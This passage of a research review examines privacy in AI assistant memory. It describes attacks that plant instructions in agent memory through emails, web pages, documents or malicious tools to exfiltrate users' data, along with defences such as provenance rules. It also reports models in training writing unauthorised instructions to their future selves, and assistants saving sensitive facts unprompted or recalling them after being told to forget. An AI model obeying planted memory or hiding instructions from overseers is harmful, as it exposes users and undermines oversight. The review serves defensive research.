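| Memobase | 38.6% | 37.9% | 33.9% | 21.6% |

Typed placeholders lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points across both sets of conversations. Untyped ones, such as MASK_1, lowered it more because the memory system could no longer distinguish a diagnosis from an address.

Permanent masking, which replaced every sensitive phrase with asterisks and never restored it, lowered mem0's score by almost 42 points. Part of that loss is intended, since many of the questions ask for the masked information. On PersonaMem-v2, which mainly tests preferences, the loss was 8 to 13 points. The loss from masking therefore depends on how often users need the assistant to repeat or use their private details.

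Accurate detection matters for usefulness as well as privacy. When GPT-5.2 replaced the specialised detector, mem0's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 32.2%, with the rest of the system unchanged.

The evidence on leakage is weaker. Chen and colleagues define leakage as the probability that an attacker recovers any sensitive item from what the cloud service can see, but their main experiments measure detection accuracy instead. Even perfect detection of sensitive phrases might not protect Dana, because an attacker could still infer the diagnosis from her other records.

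### Exact values released with consent

MemPrivacy hides the real values from the cloud service. *What to Remember, What to Reveal* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2026) presents SP-Mem, which instead keeps those values out of the memory that the agent searches.

When SP-Mem writes a memory, it extracts facts from the conversation and looks for 37 types of private information. It then replaces each private value according to its type. For example, it shortens a full name to a first name, keeps only the last four digits of a bank account number, and turns an age of 34 into "adult". A language model rewrites open-ended details more broadly, so "primary insomnia" becomes "sleep issue". The searchable memory holds the replacements, a protected store holds the exact values, and a table of keys links the two.

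When the user makes a request, the agent works out what information it needs for the task and asks for permission if that includes exact private values. If the user consents, the software retrieves those values; otherwise, the agent has to use the vaguer versions. For example, Dana's searchable memory might mention a "neurological condition", which would be enough to suggest a neurologist but not to check whether a medicine is safe for someone with epilepsy.

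Wang and colleagues tested SP-Mem with 100 invented users and 5,400 requests. The writing step detected 99.2% of private values, and 96.5% of the values it flagged were private. When a request needed only the user's preferences, exact private values appeared in 0.33% of SP-Mem's replies, compared with 16% of replies from an agent that read the whole history. When the user had refused permission, exact private values appeared in about 1.2% of SP-Mem's replies. SP-Mem never asked for permission unnecessarily, but it failed to ask in 8–16% of the tasks that needed private information.

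The detection rate may be high mainly because the test was easy. Many of the private details in SP-Mem's data, such as passport and credit card numbers, have fixed formats, whereas MemPrivacy's test users also revealed information indirectly. Anthropic's failed filter for weapons information is a reason for caution, because a detector in that work did well on invented documents but was unreliable on real ones.

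Usefulness is harder to judge because the results come from head-to-head comparisons. When the user allowed access to private information or the task didn't need it, SP-Mem won or tied 77–96% of comparisons on task completion with three other memory systems. Against an agent that read the whole history, it won or tied 45–71%, depending on the model, and lost more than half the time with Qwen3-14B. These percentages somewhat overstate SP-Mem's usefulness because they count every tie in its favour, including cases where the AI judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places.

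The leakage measure also counts only exact values. If Dana's assistant told her employer about her "neurological condition", the test would not count it as a leak. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone might identify a user from the generalised details or infer the original values, and they call for tests against stronger attackers.

### How memory leads users to reveal more

The experiments with MemPrivacy and SP-Mem use fixed conversations, so they can't show whether an agent's memory changes what users say. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) studied this in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*. They took 300 profiles from US census survey records, each with 24 attributes such as age, income, disability and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5 played each person in 80 sessions, asking an assistant for help with everyday matters.

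After each session, the assistant's model summarised the conversation. Only one of the assistant's two versions could read these summaries during later sessions. Both versions kept their summaries, so any difference in what the summaries revealed came from the conversations. Every five sessions, the model read all the summaries and guessed the user's attributes. Leakage was the share of correct guesses, with less weight on attributes that overlap, such as personal and household income.

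After 80 sessions, leakage averaged 59.3% with memory and 53.3% without it across four assistant models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered more from the same summaries, 66.3% with memory and 58.5% without. The absolute figures are hard to interpret because several attributes have only two possible values and are easy to guess. The difference between the assistants with and without memory is more informative, and it generally grew over time even though users of the assistant with memory wrote fewer words.

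Kaneko and colleagues attribute the difference to a loop. In one of their examples, a user mentions that her shifts are changing, and the summary records this. In a later session, the assistant assumes she works shifts. The user confirms it and adds a new detail, which the next summary also records. Dana's assistant could start the same loop by recommending a hotel close to a hospital "because of your seizures". If she replied that she hadn't had one since March, the memory would gain another medical fact.

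Three comparisons support this explanation:

- In their opening messages, before the assistant had replied, users of both versions stated attributes at almost the same rate (21.2% of messages with memory and 20.5% without).
- In later messages, the rates were 18.5% with memory and 12.1% without.
- With memory, 38% of the assistant's replies mentioned or assumed something from an earlier session, and users confirmed such details more than twice as often per thousand words.

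In a separate test, the researchers returned to the memory-enabled conversations as they stood after session 40 and continued them for ten sessions while another model edited the assistant's replies. This editor removed every mention or assumption of randomly chosen attributes. Users then stated 37 of every 1,000 of these attributes for the first time, compared with 58 of every 1,000 that the editor left alone. The reduction was 2.3 times as large as it would have been if each removed mention had affected only the user's next message. Mentions therefore seem to lead to further mentions in a self-reinforcing loop.

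A pilot with eight people had similar results. Each person held 30 sessions about their own life and tried not to state any of eight attributes. The assistant's memory was on for half of the sessions. By the end, the model had correctly inferred three to six of the attributes for each person. For all eight people, more attributes first became inferable while the memory was on than while it was off. For seven of them, the model inferred at least one attribute that they couldn't recall stating. Eight people are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

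### Anonymising the memory or changing the replies

Kaneko and colleagues tried to weaken the loop at several points, using two of the assistant models. One method was anonymisation, in which one step identified what a text revealed about the 24 attributes and another rewrote the text to remove it. They applied this either to each message before the assistant read it or to each summary before the software stored it. Alternatively, they left the memory unchanged and told the assistant not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm any attribute unless the user raised it.

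| Change | Leakage | Helpfulness (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory without protection | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Anonymised messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Anonymised summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Instruction about replies | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

Kaneko and colleagues favour the instruction because it removed the additional leakage from memory and barely reduced quality. The share of replies mentioning users' attributes fell from 54% to 12%. Anonymising the summaries reduced leakage slightly more but lost most of the gain in coherence.

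However, coherence measures how well a reply agrees with and builds on what the user said in earlier sessions, so a filter that removes earlier statements will almost inevitably score badly. Helpfulness, which the AI evaluator judged from the current session alone, fell only from 4.2 to 4.0 when the software anonymised summaries. Filtering may therefore harm replies less in practice than the coherence score suggests. A filter that protected a few sensitive attributes and kept details such as the number of cars in a household would probably do even less harm.

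The instruction and the filter also protect against different things. If Dana states her diagnosis in the first session, the instruction doesn't keep it out of the summary, where anyone who steals the memory can read it. The instruction only makes the assistant less likely to draw out further details. A developer could combine it with an intake filter, although the experiment didn't test this.

### Paraphrases, combinations and refusals

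A filter that recognises "epilepsy" can miss "my condition" or "the thing with my brain". Kaneko and colleagues examined this weakness with two idealised filters that rejected a simulated user's message and made the user rewrite it. The direct filter rejected any message that stated or confirmed an attribute, however the user worded it. The strict filter also rejected any message that helped narrow down an attribute when read with the rest of the session. It judged this with access to the user's true attributes, which no real filter would have.

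With the direct filter, which blocks explicit statements, leakage fell from 58% to 53%, the same level as without memory. In most of the remaining loop, a summary recorded a hint, the assistant treated the implied fact as true, and the user didn't object. A reader can therefore still infer a lot from what the filter lets through.

The strict filter lowered leakage to 47%, but also lowered helpfulness to 3.0 and coherence to 3.2, about the same as for an assistant without memory. Even this filter looked for combinations only within one session. In the MemCut benchmark described earlier, the evidence for each secret came from eight sessions on average. To catch those combinations, a filter would have to compare each new message with the whole memory and already know which secret it was protecting.

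Filtering also made mistakes harder to correct. When the assistant carried forward a wrong value, unfiltered users corrected it 31% of the time, but users behind the direct filter did so only 3% of the time, because a correction would have revealed the true value. The model then guessed the same wrong value at the next check in 52% of cases with the filter and 33% without it.

Users can reveal information by refusing to discuss a topic. With the direct filter, simulated users with a disability declined to discuss the subject 18% of the time, compared with 6% for users without one. After a refusal, the model correctly identified 38% of the users with a disability, up from 29%. It also became more likely to attribute a disability to users who had none. The users' behaviour reflected Claude Sonnet 5's judgement of what is sensitive, so real people might decline different questions. But if Dana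 told her assistant "I'd rather not talk about my health", a thorough filter would have to keep that sentence out of the memory too.

### Facts needed later and facts forbidden later

If selective admission discards Dana's penicillin allergy, the assistant will have no record to prompt it to ask about allergies. SP-Mem would store "medication allergy", so the assistant could ask for permission to see which one. MemPrivacy could show Dana "penicillin" on her phone, but the cloud model would receive only a placeholder and couldn't check whether a new antibiotic was in the same family. Dana could allow the model to receive health information, but the cloud service would then store her diagnosis as well.

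Neither strategy can remove information that Dana has already allowed to be stored. If she raises MemPrivacy's protection in June, for example, the cloud service will already have received her earlier messages in plain text.

Substitution can, however, make later deletion much easier. If Dana's phone erases the table entry for HEALTH_1, every cloud memory that contains the placeholder immediately loses its link to the word "epilepsy", and nobody has to trace the summaries and replies in which the placeholder appears. This works as long as the detector caught every mention and no backup of the phone still holds the table. Other records that imply the diagnosis would remain.

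SP-Mem has only part of this advantage. Erasing "epilepsy" from its protected store would leave "neurological condition" in the searchable memory, so the software would have to find and remove that too.

### The filter has to read the secret

Any filter that examines content must read the information it is meant to keep out, so it matters who runs it. MemPrivacy runs its detector on the user's device. Its smallest version has 0.6 billion parameters and scored an F1 of 84.7% on Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, 1.3 points below the largest version, which has 4 billion. The largest version took between 0.4 and 2.1 seconds per message, but they measured this on a data-centre processor, and a phone would probably be slower.

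In SP-Mem's experiments, by contrast, GPT-5.2-Chat built the memory from the unfiltered conversations. The researchers used the model through OpenAI's interface, so OpenAI's system processed the exact values before SP-Mem could separate them. This did no harm because the users were invented. In Dana's case, the provider might still have her message in its logs even though the memory would be clean.

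Where the real values are stored also affects what a court can obtain. An order like the one against OpenAI in 2025 could require a company using SP-Mem to preserve its protected store. A company using MemPrivacy would have only placeholders to preserve, plus any values the detector missed or the user chose not to protect. To get the other real values, the court would have to obtain the table from the user.

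### Storing the information but withholding it

A developer can avoid these difficult decisions at intake by storing everything and filtering memories after retrieval. Liu and Ding (2026) tested this approach in *What to Admit and How to Present*. Their system retrieves memories as usual, then uses a language model to label each one in light of the user's request. The labels cover features such as whom the memory concerns, how certain it is and whether it is out of date. The system then applies fixed rules to select which memories to include in the prompt.

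In one test, the agent was supposed to ignore memories from an unrelated part of the user's life, such as a history of buying bitcoin when the user wanted help with a résumé. The filter reduced failures by 29.5 percentage points with Qwen3.7-Max and 15 points with Kimi-K2.6, but it made no clear difference with GPT-OSS-120B. In another test, the agent was supposed to use a stored preference, and the filter increased failures by 5.3 or 7.6 points, depending on the version.

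Leaving a memory out of the prompt worked much better than explaining how to treat it. When a stored claim conflicted with evidence in the prompt, unfiltered memory misled the model in 91.7% of cases. Sorting the memories under headings that explained their proper use lowered this only to 82–85%, whereas the rate was zero without any memory.

Kaneko and colleagues did succeed with an instruction, but their assistant only had to avoid mentioning certain facts. Liu and Ding's model had to avoid being influenced by information it had just read, which is harder. An instruction may therefore be enough to keep Dana's epilepsy out of a conversation about hotels, but it is much less likely to stop an agent from acting on a planted instruction.

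Either the agent or the memory system can decide what to withhold. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) argue in *HEAMS* that the memory system should decide. Several agents may share one memory, so if each agent decided for itself, the information would be only as safe as the least careful agent kept it. An agent trying to finish a task also has a reason to use any information that helps, even if the user would not want it to.

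HEAMS includes a layer that can add two kinds of rule to any memory system. Retention policies control what the system stores, and recall policies control what it returns. Goel and colleagues found that recall policies could reduce inappropriate disclosure but also made the system less helpful. Both kinds of policy made the memory more resistant to poisoning with planted content. Goel and colleagues report privacy and performance separately because a system that stored nothing would pass many privacy tests but be useless.

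Withholding has a clear advantage over an intake filter because a developer can reverse a bad decision. If a recall policy hides Dana's epilepsy and she later asks about a medicine, the developer can change the policy to make the diagnosis available. But because the diagnosis stays in memory, withholding can't satisfy a rule that forbids storing it.

None of the experiments in this section directly compares intake filtering with later deletion. HEAMS comes closest, because it tests retention policies and deletion requests on the same memory systems. But it uses a separate benchmark for each, so readers can't tell from the scores which method would leave less of the same secret behind. A direct test would give three copies of an agent the same conversations, except that the third copy's would omit the secret. The first copy would filter out the secret at intake, and the second would store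 it and delete it later. Researchers could then try to recover the secret from all three copies and check how well each still helped the user.

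## Attack tests on stored memory

If an assistant forgets everything when a session ends, an attacker who breaks in gets only one conversation, and a malicious web page can mislead the assistant only while the page is in the context window. Persistent memory removes both limits. An attacker who gets into the memory store in December can read what a user told the assistant in March, and a false note saved in March can still affect what the assistant does in December.

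### Other users

In the simplest attack, one user of an agent extracts what other users have told it. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) presents an attack of this kind called MEXTRA, in which someone with ordinary access sends requests that lead the agent to repeat the stored records it has just retrieved. The attacker can't see the memory, the model's weights or the code.

The researchers attacked an agent that helps clinicians search patient records and another that shops online. Each ran on GPT-4o and had 200 earlier user requests in memory. Thirty attack requests recovered 50 of the stored requests from the clinical agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

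How an agent searched its memory greatly affected how much attackers could steal. The clinical agent compared requests letter by letter. When the researchers made it compare embeddings instead, the number of stolen requests fell from 50 to 20 with one embedding model and 27 with another. Retrieving fewer records at a time also reduced the amount stolen. Attackers who had worked out how the search operated could usually extract more.

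MEXTRA depends on users sharing a single memory, as they did in both test agents, and many products don't have this weakness. The paper acknowledges that giving each user a separate memory would limit the attack. A stranger using the same consumer assistant as Dana therefore poses little risk to her. The result matters more for shared agents, such as one used by a clinic's staff.

### Tools that collect memories

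A separate memory doesn't protect Dana from the tools her assistant uses. An assistant often includes remembered details in its requests to outside services, so a booking site might receive her diagnosis along with the date she wants. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, built an attack called SPORE that exploits this. The attacker develops a tool whose replies steer the agent into sending back more and more of the user's memory. The attacker can't open the memory store and has to wait until a user's request leads the agent to call the tool.

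Gao and colleagues filled an agent's memory with 200 records from medical conversations. With GPT-5-mini as the model, they varied how often the user's requests called the tool:

| Calls that users triggered | Where the attack persisted between calls | Records extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Nowhere | 80% |
| 20 | In the current session | 47% |
| 1 | In the current session | 14% |
| 1 | In long-term memory | 76.5% |

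In the last test, the tool's reply led the agent to save an instruction that restarted the attack during 200 later questions about an everyday topic the attacker had linked to the instruction. A single call could then do almost as much damage as 200 separate ones. When the questions were only loosely related to the topic, the attack extracted 42% of the records. MEXTRA's method, adapted for use by a tool, extracted only 3% even with 200 calls.

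SPORE also worked on two commercial agent platforms, Dify and Coze, where Gao and colleagues set up isolated agents that used mem0 for memory. SPORE extracted 29.5% to 67.5% of the records, depending on the platform and scenario.

Several defences weakened the attack in the 200-call test. A memory design that summarised records and controlled retrieval lowered extraction from 80% to 55%. Having a model screen the tool's replies lowered it to 54%, and instructing the agent not to send private data lowered it to 32.5%. Gao and colleagues recommend that software outside the model limit each tool to the kinds of record it needs, so that a weather service would never receive health records, whatever instructions the agent had read. They didn't test this, but it seems the most promising of these defences because it doesn't rely on the model to resist manipulation.

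### What would have limited the thefts

An intake filter that replaced patients' names with placeholders would have left less private information for the MEXTRA attack to extract. The clinical agent uses old requests as worked examples, and an example about PATIENT_1 is probably as instructive as one with a real name. The filter could therefore have prevented much of the harm with little effect on the agent's performance.

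A personal assistant would be harder to protect this way. If Dana's phone held the real values, SPORE would collect "HEALTH_1" from the cloud memory, plus any mention of epilepsy that the detector had missed. But a neurologist's booking system may need the real diagnosis. If the phone restored it before the assistant called the tool, a malicious tool would receive it too.

A shorter retention period would also reduce the number of requests stolen, though not always in proportion. MEXTRA recovered 59 requests when the clinical agent had 500 stored and 31 when it had 50, so cutting the memory by 90% cut the number stolen by only about half. Expiry would probably help more against SPORE, which can eventually reach most of a store.

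Deleting the records before the attack would have protected Dana if the deletion had also removed the summaries and related records, whereas deletion after discovery would only have prevented further losses.

### From write access to a web page

Early research on planted records gave the attacker considerable access. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumed that an attacker could add a few records directly to an agent's memory or knowledge base. This is realistic if the agent relies on a source that outsiders can edit, such as Wikipedia. The planted records took effect when a user's request contained a trigger phrase chosen by the attacker.

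The tests covered a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a clinical agent, using GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 models. The attack planted 20 records in the driving agent's memory of about 23,000. On average across the agents, requests containing the trigger retrieved nothing but planted records 81% of the time and led to the intended harm, such as a collision, 63% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by less than one percentage point.

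The paper's abstract reports a success rate of over 80%, which Lin and colleagues repeat, but that figure matches the retrieval rate. The success rate for the whole attack is lower. Two defences had limited effect. Filtering out unnatural text lowered the success rate against the driving agent from about 57% to 47%, and rephrasing requests lowered it to 50%. Neither defence lowered the rate for the question-answering agent.

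The same year, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that an attacker could plant records in ChatGPT's long-term memory without direct access to it. In Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, he describes how a web page or document that a user asked ChatGPT to read could write to that memory. In the macOS app, the planted memory then caused ChatGPT to send the user's messages and its own replies to an attacker's server in every new chat.

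OpenAI had introduced the memory feature only that February, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). Rehberger reported in May that a web page could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. He submitted a demonstration of the data theft in June, and OpenAI released a fix in September.

OpenAI's fix blocked the route the app had used to send data to the attacker, but web pages and documents could still write to memory. Rehberger advised users to review their memories regularly and delete suspicious ones themselves.

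### Emails that take effect months later

*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) measured how long such a planted record can go unnoticed. The attacker can only send the user an email. When the user asks her assistant to read her inbox, the assistant saves an instruction from the email. The assistant behaves normally until she discusses her finances, health, legal affairs, taxes or identity documents, and then it emails her message to the attacker. An attack counted as successful only if every personal detail in the message reached the attacker.

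The test used a simulated email assistant with four memory designs: an explicit list of facts, mem0, searchable transcripts, and recent history in the context window. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attack succeeded 80–100% of the time after 100 ordinary sessions, depending on the design. With GPT-5-mini, the success rate varied more, from 15% with the explicit list to 85% with mem0. The success rate did not decline steadily as the number of sessions grew.

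These figures are closer to a worst case than an average, because the attacker knew the assistant's instructions and memory design, and software refined each email against a copy of the system. Emails refined for GPT-5-mini worked less well on the larger GPT-5, succeeding 70% of the time with searchable transcripts, 35% with recent history, 5% with the explicit list and never with mem0. The order of the ordinary sessions also affected the success rate. With recent history, it was 100% for 14 of 20 random orders and much lower for the other six.

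### False memories about the user

An attacker can also plant something that looks like a fact about the user. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls this sleeper memory poisoning. A marketing page might make an assistant remember that Dana prefers a certain brand of drink. A more dangerous document might make it remember that she always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address, which belongs to the attacker.

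The attacker controls only a document or page that the user gives to the assistant. Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models with 700 pairs of documents and false memories. Of these memories, 500 concerned preferences, beliefs and conversation, and 200 were meant to change what an agent does with its tools. An attack had to pass through three stages:

| Stage | Conversation | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
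| The model saves the false memory | 64–99.8% | 6.5–97% |
| The system retrieves it for a related request | 90–95% | 94–98% |
| The model acts on it once retrieved | 42–85% | 60–89% |
| All three stages together | 41–74% | 3–66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest saving rates in both columns. Every model's rates were lower when a separate memory manager decided what to save. For example, GPT-5.5's fell from 99.8% to 75% for conversation and from 91.5% to 46.5% for tool use.

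Lin and colleagues warn against mistaking one stage's success rate for that of the whole attack. Claude saved only 6.5% of the tool-use memories, but it acted on 60% of those that the system retrieved for it. Multiplying its rates for the three stages gives an overall success rate of about 4%.

Unrelated requests rarely trigger a planted memory, but a memory that stays in storage can be retrieved many times. With GPT-5.4, the system retrieved a tool-use memory for 13% of unrelated requests, and the model acted on it in 14% of those cases, or about 1.8% of all unrelated requests. If the requests were independent, the chance of at least one harmful action in 100 of them would be about 84%. Real requests are not independent, but a low rate in a single test is still weak evidence about the risk over a year.

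Pulipaka and colleagues also tested the public websites, using some of the attacks that had already succeeded in their main experiments. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. Because the attacks were selected this way, the figures don't measure how often a typical attempt would work, but they show that documents could still write to ChatGPT's memory well after Rehberger's report.

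### Why a privacy filter misses planted memories

The sentence "Dana prefers Brand X drinks" contains nothing sensitive. MemPrivacy, the on-device filter described earlier, leaves ordinary preferences unmasked, and the admission filter A-MAC scores them highly. A filter that blocked every diagnosis and password would still let through this sentence and the false note about where to upload files. Both are forbidden because they came from an outsider rather than from Dana.

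The system therefore has to check where a proposed memory came from. Das and colleagues tested two rules that do this, along with a length limit and a rule that blocks sending. Each cell of the table gives the attack's success rate with Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 sessions, followed by the average success rate on seven kinds of legitimate task.

| Rule | Explicit list | mem0 | Searchable transcripts | Recent history |
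|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 74% | 80% / 94% | 85% / 99% | 100% / 86% |
| Save only the user's messages | Not tested | 10% / 76% | 5% / 89% | 5% / 75% |
| Save nothing after reading the inbox | 0% / 54% | 5% / 66% | 5% / 71% | 0% / 57% |
| Cut each record to 80 characters | 85% / 59% | 20% / 79% | 30% / 89% | Not tested |
| Block sending after untrusted content | 0% / 51% | 0% / 65% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 57% |

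Both origin rules stopped nearly all the attacks. The assistant still leaked data in 5% of tests without any memory, so memory may not have caused some of the remaining failures. The length limit was much less effective, because an attacker can write a short instruction.

Limiting what an assistant saves makes it worse at particular tasks. An assistant that saves nothing after reading the inbox can't remember a new phone number from a colleague's email. If it saves only the user's messages, it forgets its own advice. In tests where memory was stored as searchable transcripts, this rule cut Gemini's recall of its earlier suggestions from 95% to 25%. Das and colleagues conclude that the best rule depends on what people use the assistant for.

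The send-blocking rule lets untrusted content into memory but labels it. If a session reads the inbox or retrieves a labelled record, the software prevents the assistant from sending anything. Das and colleagues prove that this stops the attack as long as every derived record inherits the label. Inheritance again requires complete provenance. The assistant then cannot answer an email it has just read unless the user steps in.

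Software also has to recognise untrusted content when the user supplies it. In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, the document was part of the user's input, so a rule that trusts everything Dana sends would let it through. The rule would have to distinguish what she wrote from what she attached or pasted.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried marking outside text and telling the model not to save anything from it. This lowered the saving rate for conversational memories to 5% or less in four models, but GPT-5.4 still saved 70% and DeepSeek V4-Pro saved 79%. Another defence, which used refined instructions without the markers, held Kimi K2.6's saving rate to 6%, but the rate rose to 65% after the attacker adapted. Checking where text came from is therefore safer in the software that writes the memory than in the model's instructions.

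The model itself can also cause the problem. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into summaries they later read. A check that trusts whatever the assistant writes would miss these instructions.

An origin check does not protect Dana's privacy, however, because she told the assistant about her epilepsy herself. A rule that saves only the user's messages would still save her diagnosis. An agent that must keep out both health data and planted memories needs a filter for each.

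### Expiry and cleanup after an attack

A shorter retention period limits how long a planted record can influence the agent, but it wouldn't have prevented the attacks in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, which often succeeded in the first session after the email. An expiry date also fails if the agent keeps renewing the record. Lin and colleagues describe research on planted instructions that later memory updates reinforce, so the agent continues to follow them across sessions.

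Deleting a record after discovering it is more useful here than after a theft, because it can stop harm that hasn't happened yet. But the record is hard to notice. In the email attack, the user saw nothing unusual when the assistant saved the instruction, and some memory designs gave users no list to inspect. Even with a list, Dana might not question a plausible note about where she uploads files.

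Deleting the planted record may also leave its effects behind. Lin and colleagues report on an experiment in which an agent turned its past work into reusable procedures, some of them harmful, and then built new procedures from the old ones. Removing the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything built from them recovered more, but not all.

A company could instead restore the whole memory from a copy made before the attack, which removes the planted record and any records derived from it without tracing them. Dana would lose every useful note saved since then. As with any restored backup, the company would also have to reapply her deletion requests.

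## What deployed assistants save and fail to delete

Researchers who test memory systems can usually inspect the stored data. Outsiders can't do that with ChatGPT or Gemini, so the evidence on commercial assistants comes from donated chat histories, a few demonstrations, journalism and the companies' own documentation.

### Two audits of ChatGPT's memories

Zannettou and colleagues recruited 80 ChatGPT users, nearly all in Europe and the United States, who requested copies of their data under the GDPR and donated them. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, analysed the chat histories of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both studies found the memories in the exported chat logs, which included the text ChatGPT sent to an internal tool named "bio" when it saved a memory.

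| | Zannettou and colleagues | Zaman and Hoque |
|---|---|---|
| Memories | 2,050, from 65 of the donors | 7,051, from 766 of the donors |
| Saved at the user's command | 4.1% | 4.64% |
| Sensitive, by the study's own count | 7% (all special categories under the GDPR) | 41% (health only) |

The researchers identified commands by searching the user's message for words such as "remember" or "save". Zaman and Hoque also allowed for misspellings and included phrases in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. This method would miss requests such as "from now on, assume I'm vegetarian", so the true share of requested memories is probably somewhat higher. Even if the share were three times as high, ChatGPT would have saved nearly nine in ten memories without being asked.

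The two figures for sensitive data seem to conflict because Zaman and Hoque's 41% is misleading. Of the 2,899 entries they counted as health disclosures, 62% gave details such as age, gender or occupation, and 17% concerned habits such as diet and exercise. The language model's labels were also inconsistent. It gave 5,760 of the 7,051 entries the lowest risk score, which its instructions reserved for text that was purely general or contained no personal health data. Only 1,291 entries scored higher, so more than half of the supposed health disclosures must have received the lowest score.

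The studies' figures are much closer under a narrower count. In Zaman and Hoque's sample, 260 entries (3.7%) described symptoms or a stigmatised condition, such as a mental illness or HIV. Adding entries that named a clinic or doctor, or contained something like a patient number, raises the share to 7.3%. In the other sample, 61% of the special-category entries concerned health, or about 4% of all entries.

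A small share of entries can still affect many people. Zannettou and colleagues analysed the memories of 65 donors, who had about 32 each on average, and 35% of participants had health information in at least one. It would therefore not be unusual to find Dana's epilepsy in ChatGPT's memory.

### OpenAI's rule against saving sensitive data

According to OpenAI's help page, which Zannettou and colleagues read in January 2026, the company had trained ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user explicitly asked. They also cite a leaked copy of GPT-5's instructions that listed race, religion and health among the topics to leave out.

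The donated memories show that this rule didn't always hold. About 143 of the 2,050 entries (7%) were sensitive, but users had told ChatGPT to save only 84 entries of any kind. Even if all 84 were sensitive, ChatGPT would have saved about 60 other sensitive entries unprompted. This estimate is rough because GPT-4o labelled the entries, and it agreed with the researchers only 74% of the time on a sample of 100. Some entries may also be older than the policy.

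The rule could still have kept out a lot of sensitive information, even if it missed some. Zaman and Hoque applied the same labels to whole conversations and to memories, which allows a crude check. If ChatGPT avoided saving sensitive topics, those topics should make up a smaller share of its memories than of its conversations.

| Topic | Share of conversations | Share of memories |
|---|---|---|
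| Symptoms and physical state | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Stigmatised conditions | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Names of clinics, hospitals or doctors | 1.8% | 2.7% |

Symptoms were about half as common in memories as in conversations. OpenAI's rule could explain this, but so could the aim of leaving out short-lived details such as a headache. Stigmatised conditions, which the rule should have affected most, were about equally common in both. The comparison is imperfect because the model gave each conversation or memory only one label, and a conversation, with about six user messages on average, is more likely to cover several topics. Still, there is little sign of an effective filter for the most sensitive health information.

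Zaman and Hoque conclude that ChatGPT selectively turns passing symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. Their examples, in which they replaced identifying details with invented ones, illustrate how this could happen. One is a saved note about a persistent cough and an evening fever. But symptoms were rarer in memory than in the chats, so their counts don't support the claim that ChatGPT does this selectively.

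A model can break a rule it learned in training if it judges that the information will be useful later. The A-MAC filter has the same weakness. For users in the EU, each health memory they didn't request also raises the question of which exception in Article 9 of the GDPR allowed OpenAI to store it.

### Memories of things users only implied

Zannettou and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check whether each memory followed from what the user had written. Given the user's whole history, it classified 77% of memories as repeating or paraphrasing the user's words and 14% as logical inferences. It rated 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported, though some of these may have come from uploaded files that it couldn't access.

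In one of the weakly supported cases, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That guess is harmless and probably right. But if Dana asked how long people must stop driving after a seizure, a similar guess could create a health record about her even though she didn't mention her own health. A filter that looked only for statements about the user would miss her question, so the software also has to screen what the memory writer infers.

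### Rewriting a question before sending it

A user who doesn't trust the company's filter can remove personal details before the company receives them. Zannettou and colleagues built a tool for this called Attribution Shield. It predicts what ChatGPT might save from a message and suggests a more general wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

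The rewritten question keeps the sensitive subject, unlike MemPrivacy's placeholders, and removes only the link to the user. Dana could ask whether an antibiotic is safe for people with epilepsy and get a useful answer without saying she has epilepsy.

The researchers tested the rewriting on about 36 questions that had originally led ChatGPT to save a memory. They compared a rewriter fine-tuned on examples with one given examples in its prompt. GPT-4o judged that 94.4% of the fine-tuned rewriter's questions, and all of the prompted rewriter's, revealed less about the user than the originals. The researchers also checked the answers to the rewritten questions and found that 87% were still useful with the fine-tuned rewriter and 91% with the prompted one.

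This test is fairly easy to pass, because a rewrite only has to reveal less than the original and can still reveal a lot. The researchers didn't check whether ChatGPT saved less after receiving the rewritten questions, which is what matters most for memory. Their Nirvana example gives a reason to doubt that it would, because that request also contained no statement about the user. ChatGPT might still save "User wants to quit cannabis" after receiving the neutral question about cannabis.

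The method also suits single questions better than long-running help. If Dana wants her assistant to consider her epilepsy whenever it plans a trip, it needs a record that she has epilepsy. The rewriters also had 20 to 32 billion parameters and ran on the researchers' servers. Models of that size are too large for most phones, so a user would have to trust the model's operator with the original message.

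### Facts that came back in ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini

In August 2026, Ohrimenko tried to make three commercial assistants forget a fact. She uses these demonstrations to motivate DeLLM, her own deletion system.

The user shared a fact with ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked it to forget the fact, but it reappeared in the next exchange. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the user removed a sensitive fact from the list of saved memories and also asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot said it wouldn't retain the information but referred to it later because the original message was still in the chat history.

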